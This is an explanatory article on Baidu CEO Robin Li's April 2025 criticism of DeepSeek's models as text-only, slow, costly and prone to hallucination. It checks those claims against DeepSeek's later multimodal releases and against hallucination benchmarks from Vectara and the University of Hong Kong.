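# Robin Li's criticism of DeepSeek at Baidu Create 2025

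## What Li said in Wuhan and how it was received

On 25 April 2025 Robin Li, co-founder and chief executive of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the keynote speech at Baidu Create, the company's annual conference for software developers, in Wuhan. In it he criticised DeepSeek, a much younger Chinese company whose artificial intelligence models had become famous three months earlier. He credited DeepSeek with real advances but said its models handled only text, were slow, cost too much, and hallucinated too often (produced plausible statements that were false or had no basis in the material supplied). In the same speech he launched two Baidu models, ERNIE 4.5 Turbo and ERNIE X1 Turbo, and presented them as the remedy.

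The remarks spread well beyond the conference, partly because DeepSeek was a national favourite and partly because Baidu was using DeepSeek's models in its own products.

### DeepSeek and Baidu before the speech

DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of December 2024, is a general-purpose large language model, a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. People use it for conversation, writing and programming. It has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word, and the unit by which companies bill). DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was developed from V3 and is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. According to the Chinese news site Huanqiu, DeepSeek needed very little hand-labelled data for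 R1 and trained it largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and the training process rewards the good ones. DeepSeek reported results close to those of o1, then the reasoning model of the American company OpenAI, at a lower cost.

DeepSeek charged far less than the leading foreign companies for its API, which lets developers' software use a model over the internet. It also published the parameters of both models, so anyone could download them, run them and sell access to others. The exact term for this is "open weights", though most people involved, including Li, call it "open source".

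By 27 January, DeepSeek's app had passed ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store, according to *苹果应用商店下载量超越ChatGPT，DeepSeek究竟何方神圣？* (2025), a report by the German public broadcaster DW. On the evening of 28 January, the eve of the Chinese New Year and an unusual time to launch a flagship product, the e-commerce group Alibaba released a new version of its Qwen model and claimed that it beat DeepSeek's V3, according to DW's *阿里云推出AI旗舰模型 称超越DeepSeek-V3* (2025). Zhu Feida, an associate professor at Singapore Management University, observed in a summary published by the university that DeepSeek had driven China's technology giants towards free, open models and price competition.

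Baidu had more to lose than most companies because it had an early lead. It released its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, in March 2023, only months after ChatGPT, and claimed more than 100 million users by the end of that year. *Baidu CEO defends heavy AI investments as competition heats up* (Lim, 2025) said that this lead was under threat by February 2025. It also cited a report that Apple had struggled to make Baidu's model work on iPhones and was considering Alibaba instead. In Dubai that week, Li was asked about the new competition. He said, "Innovation can't be planned," and argued for continued heavy investment.

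His company moved faster than that remark suggests. On 13 February Baidu announced that ERNIE Bot would become free on 1 April. *Baidu shares pop after it makes ERNIE Bot, its flagship AI product* (Lim, 2025) described the move as part of China's AI price war. On 16 March Baidu launched two models. Reuters' *China's Baidu launches two new AI models as industry competition heats up* set the launch against the upheaval DeepSeek had caused. ERNIE 4.5 was a general model and Baidu's first "native" multimodal one, built from the start to take in images, audio and video as well as text. ERNIE X1 was a reasoning model that could also use outside tools. Baidu made the chatbot free that day, two weeks early. It had also promised to open its ERNIE models from 30 June and had put R1 into its search engine, Fortune reported.

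Li's promise of open models reversed his earlier position. TMTPost's *Without Applications, AI Models and Chips Like DeepSeek are Essentially Meaningless* recalls that in July 2024 he called open-source models an "intellectual tax", a translation of 智商税, Chinese slang for money that people waste because they don't know better. He argued then that closed models such as his own were more powerful and cheaper to use. Nine months later he was preparing to open-source ERNIE, and the best-known open models in China belonged to another company.

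### The passage on DeepSeek

Baidu's English press release omits the criticism of DeepSeek, so Li's remarks have to come from Chinese press reports, their translations, and an automated English digest of the event, Roadshowing's *Create2025百度AI开发者大会*. The digest garbles many names ("Deep sk" for DeepSeek) but keeps the argument in roughly its original order.

Li began by saying that companies had released or updated more than 100 large models in the previous two quarters, and that developers feared whatever they built today would soon be obsolete. He granted that the fear had some basis, since a stronger model can absorb the function of an app built on a weaker one. The technology news site TechNode (2025) reported that he advised developers to choose a suitable use, find a model that fits it, and learn some fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a particular job.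 In one of his examples, from road safety, small roadside models flag possible incidents on video, and a large model in the cloud checks the clips within seconds. He said this raised recognition accuracy for common events above 95%.

Li discussed DeepSeek in the second part of that advice, on choosing a model. He first described how Baidu used it. Baidu's cloud platform, Qianfan, hosted DeepSeek's models and gave tens of thousands of developers free access. Baidu had also added the full model to its search and maps, and, according to Chinese press accounts, to its chatbot, with what Li called very good results. (Chinese developers call the full model the 满血版, or "full-blood version", to distinguish it from the smaller models that imitate it.) But Li said DeepSeek was "not omnipotent" (不是万能的), which could also be translated as "no cure-all". He said it processed only text, while many of Baidu's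 cloud customers wanted images, sound and video. He also said it hallucinated too often for many uses, and gave an example from live online shopping. The larger problem, he said, was that it was slower and more expensive than most other large models on the Chinese market.

*Baidu cuts AI costs, takes swipe at DeepSeek's 'slow and expensive' model*, by Chang and Chen in the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES, gives substantially the same account and credits it to the Chinese outlets Blue Whale News and Sina.com. It calls the speech "unusually direct".

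Baidu's press release (2025) is gentler. It attributes to Li a list of "common pain points in the industry", the same four in the same order, but doesn't attribute them to DeepSeek. The Hong Kong site unwire.hk (2025) also described the faults as widespread in current large models, listing them as 模態單一、幻覺高、速度慢及成本昂貴 (single modality, high hallucination, low speed and high cost). Both versions can be accurate, since Li could have described the faults as general when introducing his products and attributed them to DeepSeek elsewhere in the talk, which is roughly what TMTPost reports. The press release is still less neutral than it looks, because it compares the prices of both new Baidu models with DeepSeek's. It puts ERNIE 4.5 Turbo at 40% of the price of V3 and X1 Turbo at 25% of the price of R1.

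The Financial Times translated Li's remark in the present tense, as "The market for text models is shrinking", and that version spread around the world. In Baidu's English text, Li predicts that the market for purely text-based models "will shrink" while the multimodal market grows. The Chinese version on unwire.hk also uses the future tense, 純文本模型市場將逐步萎縮 ("the market for pure-text models will gradually shrink"). These two versions are the closest to the speech, and they suggest that Li was making a forecast about a whole class of models. Headlines presented it as a report that demand for DeepSeek was already falling, but none of the coverage gives a figure for that.

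Li gave the speech on Friday 25 April, although TMTPost puts it on a Sunday. Baidu dated its press release that Friday and wrote "today", and TechNode, publishing that Sunday, wrote "last Friday". Other outlets also gave the day as Friday.

### What the criticism was for

Each of the four faults matched a selling point of the Turbo models, which Baidu advertised as multimodal, less prone to hallucination, faster than their predecessors and cheap. Baidu also said that X1 Turbo, a reasoning model built on 4.5 Turbo, outperformed R1 and the latest V3. Li's list of faults did not include reasoning, the ability that had made R1 famous.

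Li's list of complaints also fitted the main thesis of the speech, that value lies in applications. "Without practical applications, neither advanced chips nor sophisticated models hold value," he said, and the conference slogan was "Models Lead, APPs Rule". He used the same occasion to launch two models and to announce a cluster of 30,000 of Baidu's own Kunlun P800 chips, which he said could train "DeepSeek-like" models, as the Pakistani broadcaster Samaa TV reported. A skeptic might hold that against him, but the complaints are consistent with the thesis. Somebody building a shopping assistant or a call-centre product has little use for a high score in mathematics if the model can't look at a photograph, invents a discount, or takes too long to reply. Li was fairly judging DeepSeek as a component to buy, although R1 had won its reputation on other grounds.

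Fortune (2023) reported that Li was arguing for applications over models in November 2023, more than a year before DeepSeek was widely known outside the field, which suggests he didn't invent the argument to belittle a rival. He still put applications above chips and models in a 2026 interview with Time magazine, *Baidu's Robin Li on China's Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society* (Campbell, 2026). The argument suits Baidu, which had lost its early lead in models but owned large products to put them in, though that doesn't make it wrong. Baidu reported that the AI features of Baidu Wenku, its document service, had 40 million paying users.

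### Reactions

The Financial Times influenced how Li's remarks were covered abroad. Its report, whose opening is quoted in OODA Loop's news digest *Baidu founder highlights 'shrinking' demand for DeepSeek's text-based AI*, described "a striking criticism of the limitations of China's AI darling" and attributed it to Baidu's wish to re-establish itself as a leader in the field. Mukherjee (2025), in *DeepSeek demand shrinking*, for the Indian newspaper Business Standard, called it "a direct swipe". *Chinese Tech Giant Baidu Trashes Rival DeepSeek*, on the investor site TipRanks, described the remarks as surprising, given the praise DeepSeek had received since January. Both articles drew on the Financial Times, so the volume of English coverage is a poor guide to how many reporters had listened to Li. DIGITIMES and TMTPost carry more of what he said.

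Forrester's *Baidu Founder Highlights 'Shrinking' Demand For DeepSeek's Text-Based AI* summarizes comments that Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm, made to the Financial Times. Dai expected Baidu's announcement to speed up the adoption of AI in Chinese industry, lower the barriers for developers and sharpen competition between vendors. These comments concern the new models and their prices, and the summary includes nothing from Dai on whether DeepSeek hallucinated more or ran more slowly. The news reports contain no test of either claim.

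Chang and Chen wrote that the remarks "quickly ignited debate" on social media in China. They gave no examples, so it is unclear how much of the debate was ridicule and how much was agreement. Neither they nor Mukherjee quoted a response from DeepSeek or a named developer.

Baidu's shares rose more than 5% in Hong Kong that Friday, according to OODA Loop's *China's Baidu Upgrades Ernie AI Models and Slashes Prices*. The rise is hard to attribute to Li's criticism of DeepSeek, because on the same day Baidu announced two models, steep price cuts, the chip cluster and Xinxiang, an app in which several AI agents (programs that carry out a task in steps on the user's behalf) work on one request. The shares had also closed about 5.5% higher in February on the news that ERNIE Bot would be free, which came with no criticism of DeepSeek.

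### A rival that was also a customer

Several reports imply that Li criticized DeepSeek out of self-interest. He was selling a competing product, he had disparaged open models before, and his company was behind. TipRanks and Mukherjee both noted that Baidu itself had adopted DeepSeek in Qianfan, search and maps. One of the six side forums at the Wuhan conference was also about DeepSeek.

Because Baidu runs DeepSeek's models for tens of thousands of developers, it learns things about them that an outside critic does not, such as how long customers wait, what they ask for and cannot get, and what the machines cost. Li was therefore in a position to know when he said that cloud customers wanted multimodal models. He also had something to lose by criticizing DeepSeek. Dolphin Research's *Baidu (Minutes)* (2025), notes by an investment research group on Baidu's results for January to March, attributes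 the quarter's jump in cloud growth, from 28% to 42%, to DeepSeek. Baidu had integrated the models quickly and offered them at the lowest price in the industry. The quarter had ended less than four weeks before the speech.

But a business hosting an open model is hard to defend. Any other cloud company can download the same files and charge less, and an unhappy customer can take the same model to another host. A customer who builds on a closed Baidu model is harder for a rival to win over. So Baidu had reason to welcome people who came for DeepSeek and then move them to ERNIE, and the speech reads very much like an attempt to do that. According to Dolphin, Baidu had just won a great deal of business by selling DeepSeek cheaply, so calling DeepSeek "expensive" makes sense only as a comparison with other Chinese models, which is how DIGITIMES reported it.

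Self-interest probably explains why Li chose to raise these four faults in DeepSeek's models that day, but a seller with inside knowledge can be biased and still be right. Each of the four complaints is specific enough to check.

### Baidu's own turn to open weights

Baidu later followed DeepSeek in releasing model weights openly. The Financial Times and Business Standard wrote in April as if it had already done so, but it had only set a date. It kept to that date and released the weights of the ERNIE 4.5 family at the end of June 2025. In September Baidu (2025) added a small reasoning model, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B-Thinking, and said in the same announcement that its newer ERNIE X1.1 was better overall than an updated R1. Although Li had once called open source a tax on the gullible, Baidu's page on Hugging Face, the website where developers share models, now says that "true simplicity is rooted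 in open source".

Baidu only partly converted to open models. When it later released two multimodal models together, it opened the lightweight one but kept the giant ERNIE 5 proprietary, as *Baidu's Multimodal Bids* describes. DeepSeek, by contrast, had openly released V3 and R1, its best models at the time.

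## The claim that DeepSeek handled only text

Li was right that the two DeepSeek models he had in mind processed only text. He also forecast that the market for text-only models would shrink while the market for multimodal models grew. That forecast is much harder to judge, partly because he gave no date or figure.

### What V3 and R1 could take in

DeepSeek acknowledged the gap when it released V3 in December 2024, telling users to "look forward to multimodal support" (DeepSeek, 2024). TechNode (2024) also reported that the model lacked multimodal input and output. R1 had the same limit. DeepSeek's *Change Log*, which records changes to its API, first lists image input on 21 August 2026, nearly 16 months after Li's speech.

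Some users thought DeepSeek could process images because its chatbot accepted uploaded pictures. In *Doesn't support images for the Deepseek model*, a thread on the forum for the programming tool Cursor, one person reported turning images into code on DeepSeek's website with V3 or R1. Another explained that the site used optical character recognition (OCR) to extract any text from a picture, and that the model itself could not process images. OCR works well enough for a scanned invoice, but a customer's photograph of a cracked phone screen contains little or no text to extract.

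By the time of the speech, though, DeepSeek the company had published two separate models that worked with images, DeepSeek-VL2 and Janus-Pro. They show why understanding a picture and making one are different abilities.

### How a picture gets into a language model, and out of one

Inside a language model, each token is a long list of numbers. A picture can enter the model if other software first turns it into lists of the same kind. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-VL2*, set out the steps:

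1. The software resizes the picture and cuts it into as many as nine square tiles, each 384 pixels wide. It adds a thumbnail of the whole picture, which preserves the overall layout.
2. A vision encoder, a neural network already trained on images, converts each tile into a grid of 27 by 27 patches. It describes each of the 729 patches with 1,152 numbers.
3. The software merges neighbouring patches to save computing power, which leaves 196 per tile.
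4. A small network called an adaptor converts each merged patch into the format that the language model uses for words.

A picture cut into two rows of two tiles comes to 1,023 tokens, including a few markers for the ends of rows. The language model processes these tokens together with the user's question and answers in text.

To teach the adaptor this conversion, Wu and colleagues first trained it and the encoder on about 1.2 million captions and conversations about images, leaving the language model unchanged, and then trained all the parts together. Throughout, they scored the model only on the text it produced. VL2 could therefore answer questions about a photograph, transcribe a document, interpret a chart or give the coordinates of a named object, but it had no training in producing pictures.

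Janus-Pro could both understand and generate images. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Janus-Pro* that the two tasks need different representations of an image, and that using a single encoder for both usually makes understanding worse. They therefore gave the model two encoders. The one for understanding resembles VL2's. The one for generation converts an image into entries from a fixed codebook of 16,384 visual elements, so a picture 384 pixels square becomes 576 code numbers. The model learns to predict those numbers one after another, much as it predicts words, and a decoder turns the finished sequence into pixels.

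The larger version of Janus-Pro scored 0.80 on GenEval, a test of whether a generated picture matches its description, compared with 0.67 for OpenAI's DALL-E 3. But its pictures were tiny, and it had only 7 billion parameters, about one hundredth of V3's total. The largest VL2 used a language model with 27 billion parameters. Neither model was built for sound or video, and DeepSeek's change log lists no API release of either. Developers could download and run both models, but a business that called DeepSeek's API got V3 or R1.

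Li's statement was true of the models that Baidu hosted and that most people meant by "DeepSeek", but it would have been false as a claim about everything the company had published.

### Baidu's demonstrations

Baidu gave two demonstrations involving pictures at the conference, but only one is evidence that a Baidu model could process images. In that demonstration, ERNIE 4.5 Turbo identified a blurred photograph from the 1986 World Cup. Neither V3 nor R1 could have attempted this, because it requires image understanding.

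X1 Turbo, a reasoning model, produced a cartoon by sending a request to a separate program, which drew the picture. The result may be just as useful to a customer, but a text-only model can do the same if a developer connects it to a drawing program. DeepSeek's V3 already supported function calling, which lets a model send such requests, and DeepSeek had improved the feature's accuracy in a March 2025 update.

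Baidu also published benchmark scores, in which ERNIE 4.5 Turbo averaged 77.68 and OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 72.76, according to unwire.hk. The Decoder's *Baidu's new Ernie models are taking on Deepseek and OpenAI* reproduced Baidu's charts comparing the model with GPT-4o and the newer GPT-4.1. The tests included DocVQA, which asks questions about scanned documents. Baidu claimed to beat GPT-4o and match GPT-4.1. Neither outlet reported an independent test, and a model with a high average can still do poorly on the one task a buyer cares about. The scores do at least suggest that Baidu had a working image model to sell, which is all that Li's comparison with DeepSeek required.

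Li's better example was Baidu's Huiboxing platform, which makes digital hosts for live online shopping. According to unwire.hk, a seller records two minutes of video, and the system builds a likeness with matching voice, expressions and gestures, writes a sales script, and brings in pictures or clips during the broadcast. V3 could have written the script, but everything else needed other models, so a company selling such a service had good reason to care whether a model handled more than text.

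### DeepSeek's slow move to images

DeepSeek took more than a year to close part of the gap. Its first notable step used images to handle more text. In October 2025 it released a model that converts text into images before processing it. According to Fortune (2025), an image can hold the same text in fewer tokens, so a model could work through a much larger body of documents at once.

DeepSeek released V4, its next flagship, on 24 April 2026, one day short of a year after Li's speech. DeepSeek's own documents show that V4 is not natively multimodal, although some accounts say it is. In the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company presents two "language models", V4-Pro and V4-Flash, and writes near the end that it is still "working on incorporating multimodal capabilities". In a later note on test results, DeepSeek explained that V4-Flash ignored the images and other media in two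 of the benchmarks. Bloomberg also called V4-Flash "text-only", in a story that Deccan Chronicle carried as *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic’s Opus 4.8* (2026).

The confusion probably arose partly because DeepSeek was testing an image-recognition mode in its chatbot that same month. CnTechPost's *DeepSeek rolls out image recognition feature ahead of V4.1 update* reported that, besides copying out text, the mode identified Qing dynasty artefacts and turned a screenshot of a web page into working code. It did badly on optical illusions and recent electronic products, and it could not generate images or analyse video. CnTechPost dates the general release to May, while the Chinese technology outlet Machine Heart dates it to June, just before the Dragon Boat Festival. In Machine Heart's own trial, reported in *DeepSeek’s New Image‑Recognition Mode Struggles to Identify Its Own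 CEO*, the mode recognised Nvidia's chief executive but not DeepSeek's, and failed on Chinese handwriting.

Developers had to wait until 21 August, when DeepSeek put V4-Flash-Vision-Exp on its API. It published the weights at the end of that month. The new model keeps the language model of V4-Flash, according to *DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision Exp*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models. DeepSeek had added vision to an existing text model, as it had with VL2. In *DeepSeek debuts multimodal language model competitive with Opus 4.8*, Deutscher (2026) reported that, by DeepSeek's own measurements, the new model beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on two visual benchmarks.

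DeepSeek replaced it after 20 days, on 10 September, with V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek (2026) advertised the new model as having "native visual understanding", and Caixin's *China’s DeepSeek Launches Smaller, Faster AI Model* (2026) repeated the description. The design still has a vision encoder and an adaptor in front of the language model, as vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* describes, but the model also routes image tokens and text tokens differently so that they don't compete for the same internal resources.

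DeepSeek's support for media other than text still has large gaps. *Vision*, its current developer guide, lists only the Flash model as accepting images and lists no video formats. V4-Pro is still a text model. In November DeepSeek added speech recognition and speech synthesis to its API as standalone services, so developers can build a voice assistant around a DeepSeek model, but the change log lists nothing that generates images or video.

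Baidu had covered all of this months earlier with ERNIE 5.0. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (February 2026) describes training a single model from scratch to understand and generate text, images, video and audio. The model predicts the next group of tokens in every medium. This is a stronger sense of "native" than DeepSeek's. Baidu's models clearly handled a wider range of media than DeepSeek's when Li spoke, and they still do.

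### Whether the market for text models shrank

Li's forecast could mean that customers would spend less overall on text-only models, that such models would lose share in a growing market, or that developers would stop releasing them. He didn't specify which. Evidence at the time of the speech pointed against a drop in spending, since DeepSeek had just lifted Baidu's own cloud growth, according to Dolphin Research.

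Suppliers also kept investing in text models. Five months after Li's speech, Baidu itself released a small reasoning model that handles only text, according to *Baidu's Multimodal Bids*. Baidu then added a vision encoder to make a multimodal version. DeepSeek built V4 as a text model with 1.6 trillion parameters, a large investment in a category that Li expected to decline. In May 2026, when DeepSeek's image mode had barely left testing, investors were discussing a deal that would value the company at roughly $45 billion, CnTechPost reported.

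That month, DeepSeek's Hugging Face page showed about 2.6 million downloads of V4-Pro, 1.5 million of V4-Flash, and 1.7 million of DeepSeek-OCR-2, a far smaller model that takes in images. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because automated systems account for many of them and one company may download a model once and serve millions of people. Still, these figures are consistent with demand for both text-only models and models that take in images.

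In September 2026, DeepSeek planned to retire its text model V4-Pro and move users to V4.1-Flash, which accepted images and which DeepSeek said was better, faster and cheaper. It then kept V4-Pro running "in response to user demand", according to its change log. Some users may just have disliked being moved at four days' notice, but enough of them preferred the text model to the image-capable replacement to change the company's plans.

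Coding and agent work offer a plausible explanation. Programs are text, and so are error messages, terminal commands and most of what passes between an agent and its tools. Many of the tests in the V4 report involve such work. DeepSeek also asked 85 of its own developers and researchers whether V4-Pro could be their main coding model, and 52% said yes and another 39% leaned toward yes. Employees may be biased in the model's favor, but the survey shows that the company wanted to use it for coding.

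V4.1-Flash is multimodal, but vLLM has a setting that runs it as a text-only model by leaving out the vision encoder, which frees memory. vLLM's engineers recommend this setting "whenever the workload is text" and used it for their verified runs on one type of Nvidia server.

Agents also need to look at screenshots, charts and web pages, and DeepSeek gave this as a reason for adding vision in its release note for V4-Flash-Vision-Exp. The early gains varied widely by task. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks that include media files, the vision model scored 27.3, against 25.2 for the text model, which ignored the pictures. Deutscher reported improvements of more than 10% on two of DeepSeek's four visual tests.

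ERNIE's record is another reason to be cautious about assuming that customers mainly wanted a model that could handle every medium, since ERNIE 5.0 should then have been hard to beat. *Baidu's Multimodal Bids* judged that it matched the best models on some visual tasks but fell short of the leaders, including two Chinese rivals, on rankings such as LM Arena, where users vote on which model's answer they prefer. Votes don't measure sales, but they suggest that users did not choose a model by how many media it could process.

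DeepSeek's move to images supports the half of Li's forecast about multimodal models. Over 2026, the company added the image input he had criticised it for lacking, and made it standard in the Flash model that most new developers would now choose. This is weak evidence about demand for text. Once leading models routinely accept images, text-only models will lose market share even if customers send more text than ever, because customers will be sending that text to multimodal models.

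## The claim that DeepSeek hallucinated too much

Li's example of hallucination came from live online shopping. A merchant uses a language model to run a sales broadcast, and the model generates a buy-one-get-one-free offer that the merchant never made. The merchant then has to pay for the free items.

Good evidence already supported this complaint when Li made it, at least for R1. The evidence on whether Baidu's own models were better is mixed, and it suggests that ERNIE 4.5 Turbo was worse.

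### Two kinds of hallucination

HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* (2025) uses the common division of hallucinations into factual and faithfulness errors. A factual hallucination conflicts with the real world, as when a model gets a date wrong or makes up an event. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions or the supplied text, though it may be true.

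The free item is mainly a faithfulness hallucination. Encyclopedias don't list the merchant's current offers, so the model can get them right only by following the information the merchant supplied. A model with broad general knowledge could still invent a discount, so tests that ask a model to work from a supplied text are more relevant to Li's example than general knowledge quizzes.

Hallucination was already a familiar complaint about DeepSeek in China. In February 2025, researchers at Tsinghua University produced a set of slides called *DeepSeek与AI幻觉* ("DeepSeek and AI hallucination"), which defined hallucination as 一本正经地胡说八道, or talking nonsense with a straight face. In their first case, DeepSeek was asked for examples of its use in finance, and its answer included an unnamed "leading bank" that had supposedly cut its bad-loan rate by 4.2 percentage points.

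### What Vectara had measured

The best-known figures came from Vectara, an American company that sells hallucination-detection tools. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* reported that R1 hallucinated in 14.3% of its summaries and V3 in 3.9%.

Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* reports that the company gave each model 1,000 short documents, mostly news stories, and told it to summarise each one using only the facts in the passage. HHEM, a trained detection model, then compared each summary with its source and scored it from 0 (unfaithful) to 1 (fully consistent). A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The rates cover only the 831 documents that no model refused to summarise, so R1's 14.3% comes to about 119 summaries and V3's 3.9% to about 32. Each rate is the percentage of summaries flagged, so a summary flagged for one stray word counts as much as one flagged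 for a wholly invented paragraph.

Most of R1's summaries passed comfortably. Its median score was 0.91, close to V3's 0.93, but its scores varied far more, and Vectara suspected that many of the failures were borderline. The gap also shrank when Vectara replaced its detector, HHEM, with general-purpose language models as judges. Different pairs of judges gave hallucination rates of 3.1% to 4.4% for R1 and 2.0% to 3.0% for V3. R1's rate was still about 50% higher than V3's, but under HHEM it had been nearly four times as high.

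Vectara then asked people to check. For Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, the company randomly picked 50 pairs of summaries on which its detector had split, flagging one model's summary of an article and clearing the other's. Five annotators read them:

| | Hallucinated | Benign | Not benign |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 of 50 | 33 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19 of 50 | 7 | 12 |

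A benign hallucination is an addition that the source doesn't support but a reader would accept, usually because it is true. In one case, R1 described *Weekly Idol* as a South Korean television show when the article hadn't mentioned the country. In another, the police had found "plants" in "an elaborate grow house", and R1 wrote "cannabis".

These shares describe only Vectara's sample, which came entirely from articles where the detector flagged one model's summary but not the other's. They don't show that R1 hallucinated 92% of the time, or that 72% of all its hallucinations were harmless. Based on the overall rates, such articles made up at most about 18% of the total (14.3% plus 3.9%, if the detector never flagged both summaries of the same article), and R1's summary was the flagged one in at least about 79% of them. The sample therefore consisted mostly of R1's suspected failures, and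 the annotators read nothing from the large majority of articles, on which the detector gave both models the same verdict. Vectara warned that its selection may have inflated the benign share.

The sample is more informative about the detector. HHEM must have cleared most of these V3 summaries, yet the annotators found hallucinations in 19 of them, so V3's true rate was probably higher than 3.9%. When Vectara simply asked a general-purpose judge whether a summary contained hallucinations, it agreed with the annotators on only 14% of the R1 summaries, because it missed most of the benign hallucinations. That helps explain why such judges had found so small a gap between R1 and V3. Vectara had a commercial interest in showing that its detector was better, but detectors do have limits. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, gave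 the shortcomings of current detectors as a reason for developing a new method, though several of them worked at Vectara.

Whether benign hallucinations should count against R1 depends on the task. Without them, R1 and V3 were almost level in the 50 pairs, at 13 and 12, which is reassuring for someone summarising the news but less so for a merchant. R1 could correctly add "South Korean" because it had learned about the programme in training, but its training data contained nothing about this merchant's stock or this week's discounts. A model that tends to fill in details will have to guess those, so a habit that was harmless in a news summary could produce the free item in Li's broadcast.

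DeepSeek had also updated V3 by the time of the speech, and Vectara's leaderboard lists the March 2025 version with a hallucination rate of 8.0%, about double the original's. The original V3 was level with Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and slightly better than Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (4.4%). The March version was well behind both, and further behind GPT-4o (1.5%). By this measure, Li had a case against both of DeepSeek's models, though a stronger one against R1.

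### Where R1's errors came from

Since R1 is a reasoning model, Vectara tested whether its reasoning introduced the errors. It added R1's reasoning for each article to V3's prompt and told V3 to use it in writing a summary. If that reasoning had contained many made-up claims, V3 should have copied some of them, but V3's hallucination rate fell from 3.9% to 3.3%. When Vectara just told V3 to think step by step, the rate fell to 1.5%.

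The drop from 3.9% to 3.3% is only about five summaries in 831 and could be chance, but the rate clearly didn't jump towards 14.3%. The most likely explanation is that R1's notes were mostly sound and that it added the unsupported details when it wrote the final summary. V3 may also have corrected some bad notes by checking them against the article. Vectara called R1's habit of adding such details "overhelping" and guessed that something in R1's training caused it, but couldn't say what.

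Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, instead tested models on questions they must answer from memory. They used SimpleQA, whose 4,326 questions were chosen to be hard for GPT-4, and the easier TriviaQA. R1 answered more questions correctly than V3 on both, with 28.5% against 23.8% on SimpleQA and 79.0% against 76.8% on TriviaQA.

More broadly, Yao and colleagues found that the effect of reasoning on accuracy depends on how a model is trained to reason. R1 first learned from worked examples of long reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning. All four models they tested with this combined training became more accurate. Most models that had only one of the two stages became less accurate. Some of these kept trying the same flawed idea in different words, and some gave a final answer that didn't match their own reasoning.

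Many people who ran "DeepSeek" on their own computers were using one of the small models that DeepSeek had made by training other companies' models on R1's output. The smallest one that Yao and colleagues tested, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, answered 47.2% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 63.2% for the original Llama model. Some complaints about DeepSeek's hallucinations may therefore have come from people who had never used the full R1.

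Yao and colleagues measured accuracy, which counts a wrong answer and an "I don't know" the same, so their numbers are not hallucination rates. They are consistent with Vectara's results, though. R1 seems to have been somewhat better than V3 at recalling facts but worse at keeping to a given text, which Li's example depends on.

### Baidu and DeepSeek on the same test

Vectara's August 2025 leaderboard covered well over 100 models but none of Baidu's. *Beware AI's Tall Tales* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a University of Hong Kong study, compared DeepSeek's and Baidu's models directly, as part of a test of 37 Chinese and American models in a Chinese-language setting. HKU Business School publicised the results that September.

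The full report, published in Chinese as *警惕 AI“信口开河”*, gives examples of the questions. The factual ones came in three forms:

- Some asked for a precise piece of information, such as the day of the week on which Chinese New Year fell in 2020. (It was a Saturday. One model gave the wrong date and then calculated the wrong day from it.)
- Others contained a false claim. One user complains about the iPhone they had in 2000, seven years before there was one, and asks for a better phone. A model that recommends the "iPhone 2 (2001)" fails.
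- The rest made a demand that conflicted with the facts, such as asking for the line before the opening line of a famous Tang poem.

The faithfulness questions did not depend on outside knowledge. Some tested whether a model followed instructions, such as writing a short piece in which the character for "tree" appears exactly three times. Others supplied an article and asked whether a statement about it was correct, with traps such as an invented cause or a claim that went beyond the text.

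Jiang and colleagues marked most answers simply right or wrong, gave partial credit on factual questions that required several items, and converted the results to a scale of 100. The final score appears to be the average of the two parts. Higher is better:

| Model | Factual | Faithfulness | Final | Rank of 37 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ERNIE X1 Turbo | 47 | 84 | 65 | 14 (tied) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49 | 80 | 65 | 14 (tied) |
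| DeepSeek-R1 | 52 | 68 | 60 | 20 (tied) |
| ERNIE 4.5 Turbo | 31 | 72 | 51 | 30 (tied) |

The comparison between reasoning models supports Li fairly well. X1 Turbo beat R1 overall because it did better on faithfulness, the part closest to his example. R1 did better on facts, as Yao and colleagues had also found.

Among general models, ERNIE 4.5 Turbo did worse than V3 on every measure, by 18 points on facts and 8 on faithfulness. This comparison matters more for a sales broadcast than the one between reasoning models, since a host who must answer viewers at once has little time for a long chain of reasoning. On these results, a merchant who heeded Li's warning and switched from V3 to ERNIE 4.5 Turbo would have ended up with a model that hallucinated more. The best Chinese choice was ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro, which scored 73, with 88 for faithfulness.

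These faithfulness scores are less precise than they look. All 37 are multiples of four, as they would be if the test had 25 yes-or-no questions, although Jiang and colleagues don't give the number. If that is right, X1 Turbo beat R1 by four questions and V3 by one. A four-question lead could easily be luck, and a one-question lead is too small to be meaningful. The 18-point gap between V3 and ERNIE 4.5 Turbo on facts is harder to dismiss.

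Jiang and colleagues also list the DeepSeek models they tested only as "DeepSeek-V3" and "DeepSeek-R1", without dates, so it is unclear which versions they used. Their report came out in August 2025, after DeepSeek had updated both models, so the R1 in the table may be a later, better version than the one Li criticized. In that case, X1 Turbo's lead over the original R1 might have been larger.

The university's press release is misleading, because a reader who skipped the table would think the study had proved Li right. It says that "the DeepSeek series delivered relatively weaker hallucination control" and has room for improvement. It names X1 Turbo as an example of how well reasoning models do, but ERNIE 4.5 Turbo appears only in the table, 14 points below V3.

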